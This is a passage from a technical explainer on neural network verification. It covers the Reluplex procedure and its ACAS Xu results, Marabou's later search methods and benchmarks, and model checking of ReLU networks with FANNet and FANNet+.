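| Second ReLU | its input is at most 0, so v₂₂ᶠ = 0 | its input is at least 0, so v₂₂ᶠ = v₂₂ᵇ |
| Output | v₁₁, at most 1 | −v₁₁, at most 1 |
| Result | UNSAT | UNSAT |

The failure rule closes both branches. In the active branch, substitution turns the output equation into v₃₁ = v₁₁ + v₂₂ᶠ, plus auxiliary variables that must equal 0. The output must rise to 1.2, but v₁₁ is at its upper bound of 1 and v₂₂ᶠ is at its upper bound of 0, so no variable on the right-hand side can change to raise it. The inactive branch fails in the same way, with v₁₁ at its lower bound of −1. Since both branches fail, Reluplex returns UNSAT for the whole query. One split was enough because fixing the first ReLU also determined the second.

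The table uses a corrected version of the split rule. The rule that Katz and colleagues printed in 2017 changes only the bound on b and does not tie f to b. In the active branch, v₂₁ᶠ could then stay at 1.2 whatever the value of v₂₁ᵇ, so the failure rule would never apply and the printed rules could not return UNSAT for this small query. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, correct the rule by adding the equation f = b to the active branch. The inactive branch also needs f = 0. The original program probably did tie the two variables together, since it returned UNSAT for many ACAS Xu queries.

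### Avoiding splits and undoing them

Every split can double the remaining work, so much of the program's speed comes from avoiding splits. Its main tool is bound tightening. If a basic variable x equals a sum of terms cⱼxⱼ, the bounds on the right-hand side imply a lower bound on x:

x ≥ Σ (cⱼ × lower bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ > 0) + Σ (cⱼ × upper bound of xⱼ, where cⱼ < 0)

If this value is higher than the current lower bound, it becomes the new lower bound. The upper bound works the same way with the roles reversed, and each new bound may tighten others. The ReLU must be active if the lower bound of b or f rises above 0, and inactive if the upper bound of b falls below 0. In both cases the program can replace the ReLU with linear constraints and never has to split on it.

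Tightening can settle the unsatisfiable query without a split. Each hidden node outputs at most 1, and their outputs must sum to at least 1.2, so each must output at least 0.2 and both ReLUs are active. The first then requires a network input of at least 0.2 and the second requires one of at most −0.2, so no input satisfies the query. One step of this argument does not follow from the tableau equations, which is that a ReLU whose input is at most 1 has an output of at most 1.

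Simplex-based programs often tighten bounds sparingly because the calculations take time. Katz and colleagues found that in Reluplex, tightening eliminated enough ReLUs to justify that time. After every pivot, Reluplex tightened the bounds of the variable that had just become basic, and once every few thousand pivots it went through all the equations. They often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening eliminated the rest. For an ACAS Xu network, that means about 30 splits along a branch instead of 300.

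Tightening also exposes contradictions. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. The program then undoes the latest split and tries its other case, or returns UNSAT if no splits remain. Sometimes it can undo several splits at once. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already followed from the fifth. Switching the eighth, seventh or sixth would lead to the same contradiction, so the program undoes all three and returns to the fifth. SAT and SMT solvers commonly use this technique, called conflict analysis.

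Katz and colleagues describe another shortcut, which is safe only when the verdict is SAT. If the input of a ReLU can be negative only by a tiny amount ε, the solver can raise the input's lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This removes a small part of the search space. A counterexample found in the rest is still valid, so a SAT verdict is correct. An UNSAT verdict may be wrong for the original query, because the removed part could contain a counterexample.

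### Why the rules are sound and complete

The soundness proof for SAT verdicts relies on three properties of Reluplex's steps. Pivots replace the equations with equivalent ones, updates keep the equations true, and bounds only get tighter. When ReluSuccess applies, the current values satisfy all the equations, the current bounds and every ReLU, so they also satisfy the original bounds, which were no tighter.

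For UNSAT, Katz and colleagues show that the rules cannot lose a real solution. Suppose the query has a solution, and follow it through the search:

- Pivots, updates and repairs leave the bounds alone, so the solution stays within them.
- Bound tightening removes only values that the equations and existing bounds already exclude, so it cannot exclude the solution.
- A split sends the solution into the active branch if its value of b is at least 0, and into the inactive branch if it is at most 0.
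- The failure rule cannot close the branch that contains the solution. If a basic variable is too small there, it has a larger value in the solution. Some non-basic variable must then differ from its value in the solution in the direction that helps. Since the solution respects all bounds, that variable has room to move, which means it has slack.

At least one branch therefore stays open or ends in SAT. If every branch ends in UNSAT, there was no solution.

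Completeness requires only that some sequence of steps reaches a verdict. The proof uses a brute-force sequence that splits on every ReLU first. Each branch is then a linear problem, which simplex with Bland's rule solves in finitely many steps. This part of the argument depends on the corrected split rule, because without it, a solution to the linear problem might not satisfy the ReLUs.

To be practical, the search has to finish without splitting on every ReLU at the start. Reluplex guarantees termination by limiting repairs. It splits on each ReLU at most once along any branch. Between splits, it can repair each ReLU only a limited number of times, and the simplex run after each repair terminates.

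### From the rules to the program

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues estimate is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. A large network can require millions of pivots, during which the numerators and denominators of exact fractions can become very large. Their program therefore uses double-precision floating-point numbers, which round most results slightly.

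Each pivot calculates new coefficients from old ones, so small rounding errors can build up. The program avoids pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, since these magnify errors. After every 5,000 pivots, it also measures the accumulated error by inserting the variables' current values into the original equations and adding up the differences between the two sides. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one. Rebuilding usually takes far fewer pivots than the search had made, so it introduces less error. Most of the ACAS Xu experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

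Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness". One reason is that the check compares the current values with the original equations but does not examine the bounds derived earlier, perhaps from a tableau that had already drifted. A slightly wrong bound can make the program discard a branch that contains a counterexample. Such an error would be hard to notice, because no single run of the network can test an UNSAT verdict.

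They suggested that future work could remedy this by repeating the floating-point solution in exact arithmetic or by producing a proof that a separate program could check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) later took the second approach in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*.

### The ACAS Xu results of 2017

The program combined a modified version of GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, with an engine for the ReLU rules and a small component that managed splits. Katz and colleagues ran it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The earlier sections described properties 1 to 6, and the other four each concern one network:

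- Property 7, on network 1_9, forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.
- Property 8, on network 2_9, also assumes a large vertical separation. After a previous advisory of weak left, the network must advise either clear-of-conflict or weak left again.
- Property 9, on network 3_3, requires strong left when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advisory was weak right.
- Property 10, on network 4_5, requires clear-of-conflict when the intruder is far away.

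In the results below, the times and splits are totals over each row's networks. The depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over those networks.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Time in seconds | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
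| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 instances, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found a violation in 36 and timed out on 5. The times add up to about ten days, not counting the timeouts.

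Of the 36 networks, 35 violate property 2, which means they can rate clear-of-conflict as the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, which was a turn for all 36. The verdicts are still correct, but the system did not need to satisfy this property.

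For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from that of the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, which supports this SAT verdict from outside Reluplex, and the developers planned to retrain the network to remove it. The paper has no comparable check for the 130 UNSAT verdicts, which depend on the program's arithmetic, so later reruns of Reluplex on the same networks are worth examining.

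Reluplex averaged about 2.7 hours per solved network on property 1, compared with about 5 minutes on property 4. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading and confines its position to a small area, while property 1 allows any bearing and any heading. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undetermined at the start, which probably explains much of the difference. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 partly to its large input region and partly to the particular network. Region size cannot explain all the variation, because properties 1 and 2 use the same region, yet the single network that satisfies property 2 took less than 8 minutes.

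Reluplex's search stayed far from the worst case. For property 1, it made about 37,000 splits per solved network and reached an average maximum depth of 47. If every branch had gone to that depth, there would have been more than 10¹⁴ branches. The deepest search, for property 8, nested only 69 splits in a network with 300 ReLUs.

### Tests of local robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change a network's advisory. They call a network δ-locally-robust at a point if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from that point by at most δ in each coordinate. SAT means a nearby input gets a different advisory, and UNSAT means none does. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrarily chosen points, with five values of δ at each. The table's columns are the values of δ, and each cell gives the verdict and the time taken to reach it,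 in seconds.

| Point | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

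None of the 25 queries timed out. For points 1 and 4, the largest safe δ is between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries in that range could locate it more precisely. At the other three points, the network is robust up to at least δ = 0.1.

These verdicts allow a modest consistency check. A larger neighbourhood contains every smaller one around the same point, so a counterexample at δ = 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.075 and 0.1. If a row had an UNSAT at a larger δ than a SAT, one of the two verdicts would be wrong, but no row does.

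UNSAT times fall steadily as δ shrinks, from about four hours to six seconds at point 5. SAT times do not follow this pattern. At point 4, Reluplex found a counterexample in 2 seconds for the largest neighbourhood but took 1,168 seconds at δ = 0.05. A proof has to rule out every branch, but a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, so its time depends partly on where it looks first.

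## What did Marabou change?

Marabou began in 2019 as a from-scratch implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own simplex engine. Its developers later replaced most of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that simplifies each query before searching, uses the network's structure to tighten bounds, and by default no longer runs the Reluplex procedure.

A verdict from Marabou can therefore come from several different procedures, which affects how much its agreement with another tool shows. Reluplex and the 2019 Marabou use much the same procedure, so agreement between them is mainly a check on the programming. Agreement between Reluplex and Marabou 2.0 is also a check of one search method against another.

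### Simplifying the query

The preprocessor passes bounds back and forth through all the constraints, which often shows that some ReLUs must be active or inactive before the search starts. Reluplex needed five steps for the satisfiable query from the previous section, with an input from 0 to 1 and an output from 0.5 to 1. As shown earlier, the input bounds alone make the first ReLU active and the second inactive. The preprocessor replaces both with linear equations, merges variables that must be equal and removes constants. This leaves one variable between 0.5 and 1, and any value in that range is a counterexample.

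The first version of Marabou also propagated bounds in this way, but propagation could take up much of the running time. A better data structure in version 2.0 made propagation about 60 times faster.

A new pass in version 2.0 changes how Marabou splits on a ReLU. In the corrected rule from the previous section, the active branch gains the equation f = b, and each new equation forces simplex to recompute its tableau. Version 2.0 avoids adding equations during splits by introducing a variable a = f − b for each ReLU at the start, with a ≥ 0. To make the ReLU active, it sets the upper bound of a to 0, which forces f = b. To make it inactive, it sets the upper bound of f to 0, and then a ≥ 0 forces b ≤ 0. Wu and colleagues found that the simplex engine's running time fell by more than 50%. Marabou also needs much less memory, because it no longer saves the whole tableau at every split.

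### Bounds from the whole network

Reluplex tightened bounds one equation at a time. Marabou 2.0 adds a network-level reasoner, which reconstructs the network's layers from the constraints and carries bounds through them from input to output. It offers seven methods for this. The default, DeepPoly, is closely related to CROWN and gives each node upper and lower bounds that are linear expressions in earlier nodes, rather than plain numbers.

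A ReLU whose input b can take either sign has a bend, so DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines. If b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

f ≤ u(b − l) / (u − l).

The lower line is either f ≥ 0 or f ≥ b, whichever encloses the smaller area. For an input b between −1 and 1, the upper line is f ≤ 0.5b + 0.5. It is exact at both ends, where it gives 0 and 1, but at b = 0 it allows an output of up to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

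This is enough to settle the unsatisfiable query from the previous section, in which the input ranges from −1 to 1 and the output must be at least 1.2. The first hidden node outputs at most 0.5v₁₁ + 0.5, and the second at most −0.5v₁₁ + 0.5. In their sum, the input cancels:

v₃₁ ≤ (0.5v₁₁ + 0.5) + (−0.5v₁₁ + 0.5) = 1.

The verdict is UNSAT, and no split is needed. Plain interval arithmetic allowed an output of 2, but the linear bounds keep the input v₁₁ in the formula, so they account for one node's limit falling as the other's rises.

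A relaxation of this kind includes every behavior the network can produce and some it can't. If the relaxed bounds rule out a violation, the property holds; otherwise, the search continues. Each split narrows some of the bounds, which brings the lines closer to the true function. Marabou therefore repeats the analysis at every new branch and passes the results to the search.

### DeepSoI

In the previous section, two Reluplex repairs kept undoing each other until a split ended the cycle. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepSoI, a procedure that handles all the ReLUs together. It is named after the sum of infeasibilities, a measure of total constraint violation in optimisation.

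DeepSoI first solves a linear relaxation of the query, in which each ReLU has to satisfy f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and the upper line given above. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the query. If the solution happens to satisfy every ReLU exactly, it is a counterexample. Otherwise DeepSoI calculates an error for each ReLU:

error = min(f − b, f).

The first term is zero when the ReLU behaves as an active one should, and the second is zero when it behaves as an inactive one should. Neither term can be negative under the relaxation, so the errors sum to zero only if every ReLU is correct. The task is then to reduce that sum to zero.

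A linear solver cannot minimise this sum directly, because the minimum of two terms is not linear. DeepSoI picks one of the two terms for each ReLU, which makes the sum linear, and then uses the solver to minimise it. The small network is again the example, now with an input from −1 to 1 and an output of at least 0.5.

| Term for first ReLU | Term for second ReLU | Sum | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
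| active | active | v₃₁ | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | v₃₁ − v₁₁ | 0, for example at v₁₁ = 0.5 |
| inactive | active | v₃₁ + v₁₁ | 0, for example at v₁₁ = −0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | v₃₁ | 0.5 |

Suppose the relaxation's first solution has an input of 0 and hidden outputs of 0.5 and 0. The first ReLU's output is then 0.5 too high. An input of 0 counts as active, so DeepSoI starts in the first row, where the sum cannot fall below 0.5. It then picks a ReLU at random and switches its term. Either switch brings the sum to 0, so the verdict is SAT.

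With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ rows, too many to try, so DeepSoI takes a random walk through them. It always accepts a switch that lowers the sum and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape dead ends. With the paper's settings, it accepts an increase of d with probability e^(−10d), which is about 37% for an increase of 0.1 and 0.7% for an increase of 0.5. After two rejected switches, DeepSoI stops and Marabou splits on a ReLU, preferring the one whose recent switches changed the sum most, since fixing that ReLU is likely to lead quickly to a counterexample or a contradiction.

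The random walk would eventually reach every row, but nobody has a useful upper bound on how long that would take. Completeness comes from the splits. In exact arithmetic, the randomness cannot make a verdict wrong, because SAT requires a sum of zero and UNSAT requires every branch to fail. The randomness can change which counterexample the tool reports and whether the tool finishes before the time limit.

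### Reluplex and DeepSoI on the same queries

The 2022 paper compares the two procedures inside Marabou on 990 queries, 90 for each of 11 networks, with one processor thread and a limit of one hour per query. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and traffic signs (GTSR), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). Each has between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

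| Networks | Queries | Solved by Reluplex | Solved by DeepSoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (3) | 270 | 79 | 136 |
| TaxiNet (3) | 270 | 53 | 247 |
| CIFAR10 (3) | 270 | 39 | 167 |
| GTSR (2) | 180 | 92 | 180 |
| Total | 990 | 263 | 730 |

On three of the larger networks, the Reluplex procedure solved no queries. Part of the difference may come from Gurobi, which solved the linear problems in the DeepSoI runs. Another comparison in the paper separates the causes better. A search that used the same starting bounds and splitting rule, but only solved the relaxation at each branch, finished 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI raised the total to 711, and the new splitting rule then raised it to 730.

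In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran five configurations on all 990 queries and observed no inconsistent results. One of the five used Gurobi to solve a mixed-integer encoding of the query, so the lack of inconsistencies is some evidence that different search methods reach the same verdicts. But all five started from the same DeepPoly bounds, and an error in those bounds could have caused the same wrong verdict in all of them.

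### Several processors and an outside solver

In its split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides a query among several processors, and it divides the hard parts again as processors become free. The result is UNSAT only if every part returns UNSAT. By default, Marabou divides the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and splits on ReLUs if it has more. For example, dividing the input range of the small network at 0 gives two parts, −1 to 0 and 0 to 1, and the preprocessor can determine both ReLUs in each part.

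A second mode gives every processor the whole query with a different random seed. DeepSoI then takes several random walks at once, and one may find a counterexample sooner than the others.

Marabou can optionally use Gurobi in three ways. Gurobi can compute tighter bounds for the network-level reasoner, or it can replace Marabou's own simplex engine inside DeepSoI. The third way is the `--milp` option, where Marabou does only the preprocessing and bound analysis, then passes Gurobi a mixed-integer encoding like the one described earlier. Gurobi does all the searching in that mode, so Marabou uses neither Reluplex nor DeepSoI to reach the verdict.

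Offering both methods is useful because they tend to succeed on different queries. In the 2022 test, the mixed-integer configuration solved 77 queries on the smallest MNIST network and DeepSoI solved 70. On one of the TaxiNet networks, the mixed-integer configuration solved 40 and DeepSoI solved 71.

The name "Marabou" can thus refer to any of the following.

| Version or setting | What searches for the verdict |
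|---|---|
| First release, 2019 | the Reluplex procedure, with Marabou's own simplex engine |
| Test of 2022 | DeepSoI, with Gurobi for the linear problems |
| 2.0, default | DeepSoI, with DeepPoly bounds at every branch |
| 2.0, split-and-conquer | several copies of the engine, each on part of the query |
| 2.0, `--milp` | Gurobi, after Marabou's preprocessing and bound analysis |

Marabou can also optionally produce a proof certificate with each UNSAT verdict. In version 2.0, this option works with only some of the other features and does not work with parallel solving.

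Anyone repeating a comparison with Marabou needs to know its version, search procedure, linear solver, number of processors and time limit. The date of a comparison rules out some configurations. The 2020 *NNV* comparison, for example, predates the DeepSoI paper by two years. A version number can be too coarse because the code changes between releases, so Wu and colleagues identify the versions they tested by exact source-code revision.

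### How much faster version 2.0 is

Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early revision of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications: infinite loops in robot navigation, haze on traffic signs, explanations of digit classifications, and activation patterns in the ACAS Xu networks. Each query ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and up to an hour of computing time, and neither version used an outside solver.

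Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

The gains varied widely. Version 2.0 solved one satisfiable robot-navigation query in half a second, compared with 1,763 seconds for the early version, but it took more than 10 seconds on another that the early version solved in 0.1 seconds. Version 2.0 also decided five robot-navigation queries on which the early version ran out of time, returning UNSAT for each within 6 to 14 minutes.

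### Competition results

Marabou's best-known result is its second place overall in the 2023 annual competition, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. It also ranked first among the tools that ran without a graphics processor (GPU). Marabou solved 594 instances, compared with 721 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 452 for NeuralSAT, which had the third-highest count. Marabou's developers acknowledged a clear gap between their tool and the GPU-based ones, especially on larger networks, and planned to add GPU support.

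That ranking is now out of date. Marabou is not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025 or the 13 that Ladner and colleagues ranked in 2026, so those results do not show how it would compare with current tools. α,β-CROWN won both times. The field has also largely moved to GPUs. In 2026, ten of the 13 entries used a machine with a GPU, and the other three came ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

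For a study of whether verifiers agree, speed matters mainly because a slower tool times out on more instances, leaving fewer verdicts to compare.

### Learning from failed branches

Research on Marabou has continued outside the competition. Much of it concerns conflict-driven clause learning, a technique that greatly improved solvers for purely logical problems. When Reluplex found a contradiction, it could undo several splits at once. Clause learning also records which splits caused the contradiction, so that the solver never tries the same combination elsewhere in the search.

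Suppose the solver has split on five ReLUs and reaches a contradiction that depends on only two of those choices, that ReLU 2 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive. The solver then adds a clause to the query requiring ReLU 2 to be inactive or ReLU 5 to be active. It will now skip every branch that combines the two original choices, which rules out a quarter of all possible combinations.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses Marabou's proofs to find which choices contributed to a failure. When a branch fails, Marabou can produce a weighted sum of the query's equations that no values within the current bounds can satisfy. PICID checks where each bound in that sum came from. If it came from a split, PICID adds the opposite choice to the clause. If Marabou derived it from other bounds, PICID traces those back in the same way. Bounds from the original query add nothing to the clause, because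 they hold in every branch.

PICID also divides the work differently from Marabou. CaDiCaL, an established solver for logical formulas, searches over which ReLUs are active or inactive, and Marabou checks whether the linear constraints allow each set of choices. This is the usual design of an SMT solver. Isac and colleagues report that PICID clearly outperformed two existing tools that write proofs in the same format, a network verifier and an SMT solver. That comparison does not show how PICID compares with the fastest tools, most of which produce no proofs.

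Shorter clauses rule out more combinations, so PICID removes unnecessary steps from a proof before deriving the clause from it. It uses a variant of an algorithm from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which aimed to make Marabou's proofs smaller and quicker to check. The network verifier NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, already used clause learning but did not derive its clauses from proofs.

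*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) carries the clauses over from one query to the next. This is safe when the new query only tightens the old one, for example by allowing a smaller set of inputs. A combination of ReLU states that was impossible for the larger set is still impossible for the smaller one. Such sequences are common. The local robustness tests in the previous section used five neighbourhood sizes around each point. Reusing clauses in Marabou made such tasks up to 1.9 times faster.

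### Reluplex and convolutional networks

Other work builds on the original Reluplex program, which accepts only fully connected networks. Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, and pooling layers, which shrink the result. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs an image through these early layers and uses Reluplex only on the fully connected layers that follow. If Reluplex finds a counterexample among the inputs to those layers, the method works backwards to an image that might produce it.

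In their experiment on a handwritten 6, Reluplex found no violation when each of these intermediate values could change by up to 0.2. At 0.3, it found values that the network classified as a 5, and at 0.5 it also found some classified as an 8.

These verdicts cover less than a verdict on the whole network would. "No violation" means that no nearby set of intermediate values changes the classification, but it doesn't rule out a similar-looking image that does. A violation may have no matching image, in which case the method discards it. The step that reverses pooling can lower values but never raise them, so an image it produces may not give the intermediate values that Reluplex found. Xu and colleagues tested a few digits on one network and gave no running times.

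Marabou can encode convolutional layers directly, so it does not need this detour. Seven of the 11 networks in the 2022 test were convolutional, and DeepSoI returned verdicts on all seven.

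## How does a model checker examine the same network?

A model checker treats a network as a system that moves from state to state, whereas Reluplex and Marabou treat it as a set of constraints. FANNet and its successor FANNet+ use the model checker nuXmv to analyze ReLU networks in this way.

### States, transitions and labels

Model checkers commonly represent a system as a Kripke structure, which has four parts:

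- a set S of states
- a set I of initial states, all of which belong to S
- a transition relation δ, which contains the pair (s, t) if the system can move from state s to state t
- a labelling function L, which lists the basic statements that are true in each state

For a classifier, a useful basic statement is "the network outputs class 0". Requirements combine such statements using temporal logic, which adds operators for time. G p means p is true in every state from now on, F p means p is true now or in some later state, and X p means p is true in the next state. If the correct class is 0, the requirement "the output is always correct" becomes G(output = 0).

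Naseer and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLUs and two output classes. They take one input and let noise add either 0 or 1 to each of its two values, which gives four combinations. Each combination could end in class 0 or class 1, so there are eight output states, plus the initial state. The model allows a move from any of these nine states to any of the eight output states, so there are 72 transitions. In general, n noise combinations and C classes give 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions.

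A trained network gives only one class for each noise combination, so at most four of the eight output states can occur. The checker must determine which ones, and the requirement fails if any of them has the wrong class.

The hidden nodes have no states of their own. No basic statement about the output class changes while the input passes through the hidden layer, so the model goes straight from the input to the result in a single step, called a jump transition. The network's calculation still happens within that transition.

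### One state for every noise value

FANNet tests local robustness. It starts from a test input that the network classifies correctly and checks whether changing each value by up to a given percentage can change the class. Noise of N percent turns a value x into x + x·N/100, so large values change more than small ones. Katz and colleagues' robustness tests instead allowed the same absolute change δ in every coordinate.

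The procedure has three stages:

1. FANNet translates the weights and ReLUs into nuXmv's input language and runs the model without noise, to check that it gives the known classes.
2. It allows a wide range of noise and asks nuXmv for a counterexample. If there is one, FANNet narrows the range and asks again. The widest range at which no test input changes class is the network's noise tolerance.
3. To collect more counterexamples, it adds each one to the requirement as an exception and runs the checker again.

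In FANNet, N is a whole number, so the range ±1% contains three values for each input (−1, 0 and 1) and ±10% contains 21. With k noisy inputs, there are 3^k combinations at ±1% and 21^k at ±10%. This rapid growth, called state-space explosion, is the best-known weakness of model checking. Naseer and colleagues measured it on a network that predicts heart disease, with noise on four of its inputs.

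| Noise range | Noise combinations | States | Transitions | FANNet's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 3⁴ = 81 | 163 | 26,406 | 7 minutes |
| ±2% | 5⁴ = 625 | 1,251 | 1.6 million | 3.8 hours |
| ±10% | 21⁴ = 194,481 | 388,963 | 151 billion | 24 hours |

Whole-number noise gives a finite number of cases, so ordinary testing could also check them all. On a smaller network, exhaustive testing in MATLAB was much faster than FANNet over the noise ranges that Naseer and colleagues tried, but its time and memory use grew more quickly as the range widened.

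### Merging the states

FANNet+ does not list the noise values. It represents the noise on each input by a symbol and moves the limits on that noise from the model into the requirement, which becomes

G Φ₁ ∨ F ¬Φ₂,

where Φ₁ means "the output is correct" and Φ₂ means "the noise is within its limits". The formula requires that either the output is always correct or the noise at some point exceeds its limits. The only way to break it is to produce a wrong output while the noise stays within its limits, which is exactly the violation FANNet looked for.

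Output states now differ only in their class label, so FANNet+ merges all states that share a label. This reduces the example from nine states and 72 transitions to three states and six transitions. The heart disease model also has three states, whatever the noise range.

Merging states that share a label is not safe in general, because two states might both be labeled "correct" while only one can lead to an error later. Naseer and colleagues state their merging rule as a conjecture and do not prove it. The rule is safe for these models because output states with the same label also have the same possible futures.

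The underlying problem is still hard despite the small number of states. The solver has to determine whether any permitted noise leads to the wrong class, and for a ReLU network that is the NP-complete problem described earlier. FANNet+ no longer spreads this work over thousands of states but leaves it to the solver's arithmetic.

### Results on two medical networks

Naseer and colleagues compared the two versions on a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia and on the heart disease network. Both networks are much smaller than an ACAS Xu network.

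| | Leukaemia | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 genetic attributes | 13 patient attributes |
| Hidden layers | 20 nodes | 20, 10 and 10 nodes |
| Parameters | 141 or 160 | 622 |
| Accuracy on test data | 94% | 86% |
| Test inputs examined | 32 | 36 |
| Noise tolerance | 11% | below 1% |

The published sizes of the leukaemia network differ. The 2023 paper gives 141 parameters, while Naseer, Hasan and Shafique's code repository, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, lists 160. *FANNet*, which first described the network, gives it six input nodes but only five genes. The sixth node is probably a constant that supplies the bias, since 6 × 20 + 20 × 2 = 160. A count of 160 also fits the claim that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times as many parameters, because an ACAS Xu network has 13,305.

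For the heart disease network, noise affected only the four attributes with continuous values, since discrete ones are less likely to contain small measurement errors. Even so, this network was far less robust than the leukaemia network. At 2% noise, 5 of its 36 test inputs could change class, and at 10%, 13 could. Of the 32 leukaemia inputs, none could change class at 11% noise, 3 could at 20%, and 8 could at 40%.

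FANNet and FANNet+ found the same noise tolerance for each network, but FANNet+ was much faster. With ±10% noise on the heart disease network, the running time fell from more than 24 hours to 15 seconds. On the leukaemia network it fell from about 2.4 hours to under a second, which seems to be the source of the reported speed-up of "up to 8000" times. The matching results are some evidence that merging did not change the verdicts, but they are not an independent check because both versions use nuXmv.

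An UNSAT verdict from FANNet also covers less than one from Reluplex, because it applies only to whole percentages of noise. At ±11%, each input has 23 possible noise values, so five noisy inputs have 23⁵ combinations, or about 6.4 million. FANNet's verdict covers all of these, but a solver that allowed every real number in the range might find a violation at, for example, 3.5%. Both verdicts would be correct for the query each tool received.

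FANNet and FANNet+ also used their counterexamples to study which inputs were most sensitive. With noise of up to 40%, none of the counterexamples FANNet found for the leukaemia network in five minutes had positive noise on the fifth input, which wrongly suggested that the network was completely insensitive to such noise. FANNet+ found many more counterexamples in the same time, and a few of them had positive noise on that input.

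### Sampling a region at fixed steps

Each medical test examines a small neighbourhood of one known input, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of inputs and has no such starting point. FANNet could not handle the ACAS Xu properties within a 24-hour limit. Making the inputs symbolic does not solve the problem, because the bounds of a large region then become part of the requirement, which can grow too large for the model checker.

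FANNet+ therefore examines only part of the region, in one of two ways. The simpler, which Naseer and colleagues call coarse-grain verification, samples each input at fixed steps and checks the resulting grid of points. It works well when violations fill a large part of the region, but it can miss those that fill only a small part.

In the small network from the earlier sections, the output equals the input for inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose the property is that the output never lies between 0.33 and 0.34. A grid with a step of 0.1 checks 11 inputs. The outputs closest to the forbidden range are 0.3 and 0.4, so the search ends with NF. A solver that works with real numbers treats the input as an unknown and solves for it, returning SAT with an input such as 1/3. The property is false, but the grid contains no input that violates it.

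A finer grid with a step of 0.01 is sure to find the violation, because the forbidden range is 0.01 wide. But the user has to know the width of a violation before choosing the step, and fine grids take much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Five inputs with 101 values each give about 10 billion points.

The ACAS Xu grids were much coarser than that. For properties 1 and 2, the step was 10,000 feet for distance, 1 radian for each angle and 500 feet per second for each speed. If the distance has an upper limit of 60,760 feet, its range is less than 5,000 feet wide, so the grid has only one distance. The grid also has only one intruder speed and seven values of each angle. The grid search found no violations, although Reluplex had found violations of property 2 in 35 networks.

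The step sizes printed for property 3 are 10⁻⁹ for every input, which would give 300 billion values for distance alone. But Naseer and colleagues report that each run took only a few seconds, so the checker cannot have gone through a grid of that size point by point.

### Random input segmentation

The second way lets some inputs vary over their full range and fixes the others at random values. It works as follows:

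1. Divide the range of each input into a chosen number of equal segments.
2. Choose one input to leave free.
3. Choose a segment for each of the other inputs, and fix each input at a random value from its segment.
4. Ask the model checker whether any value of the free input causes a violation.
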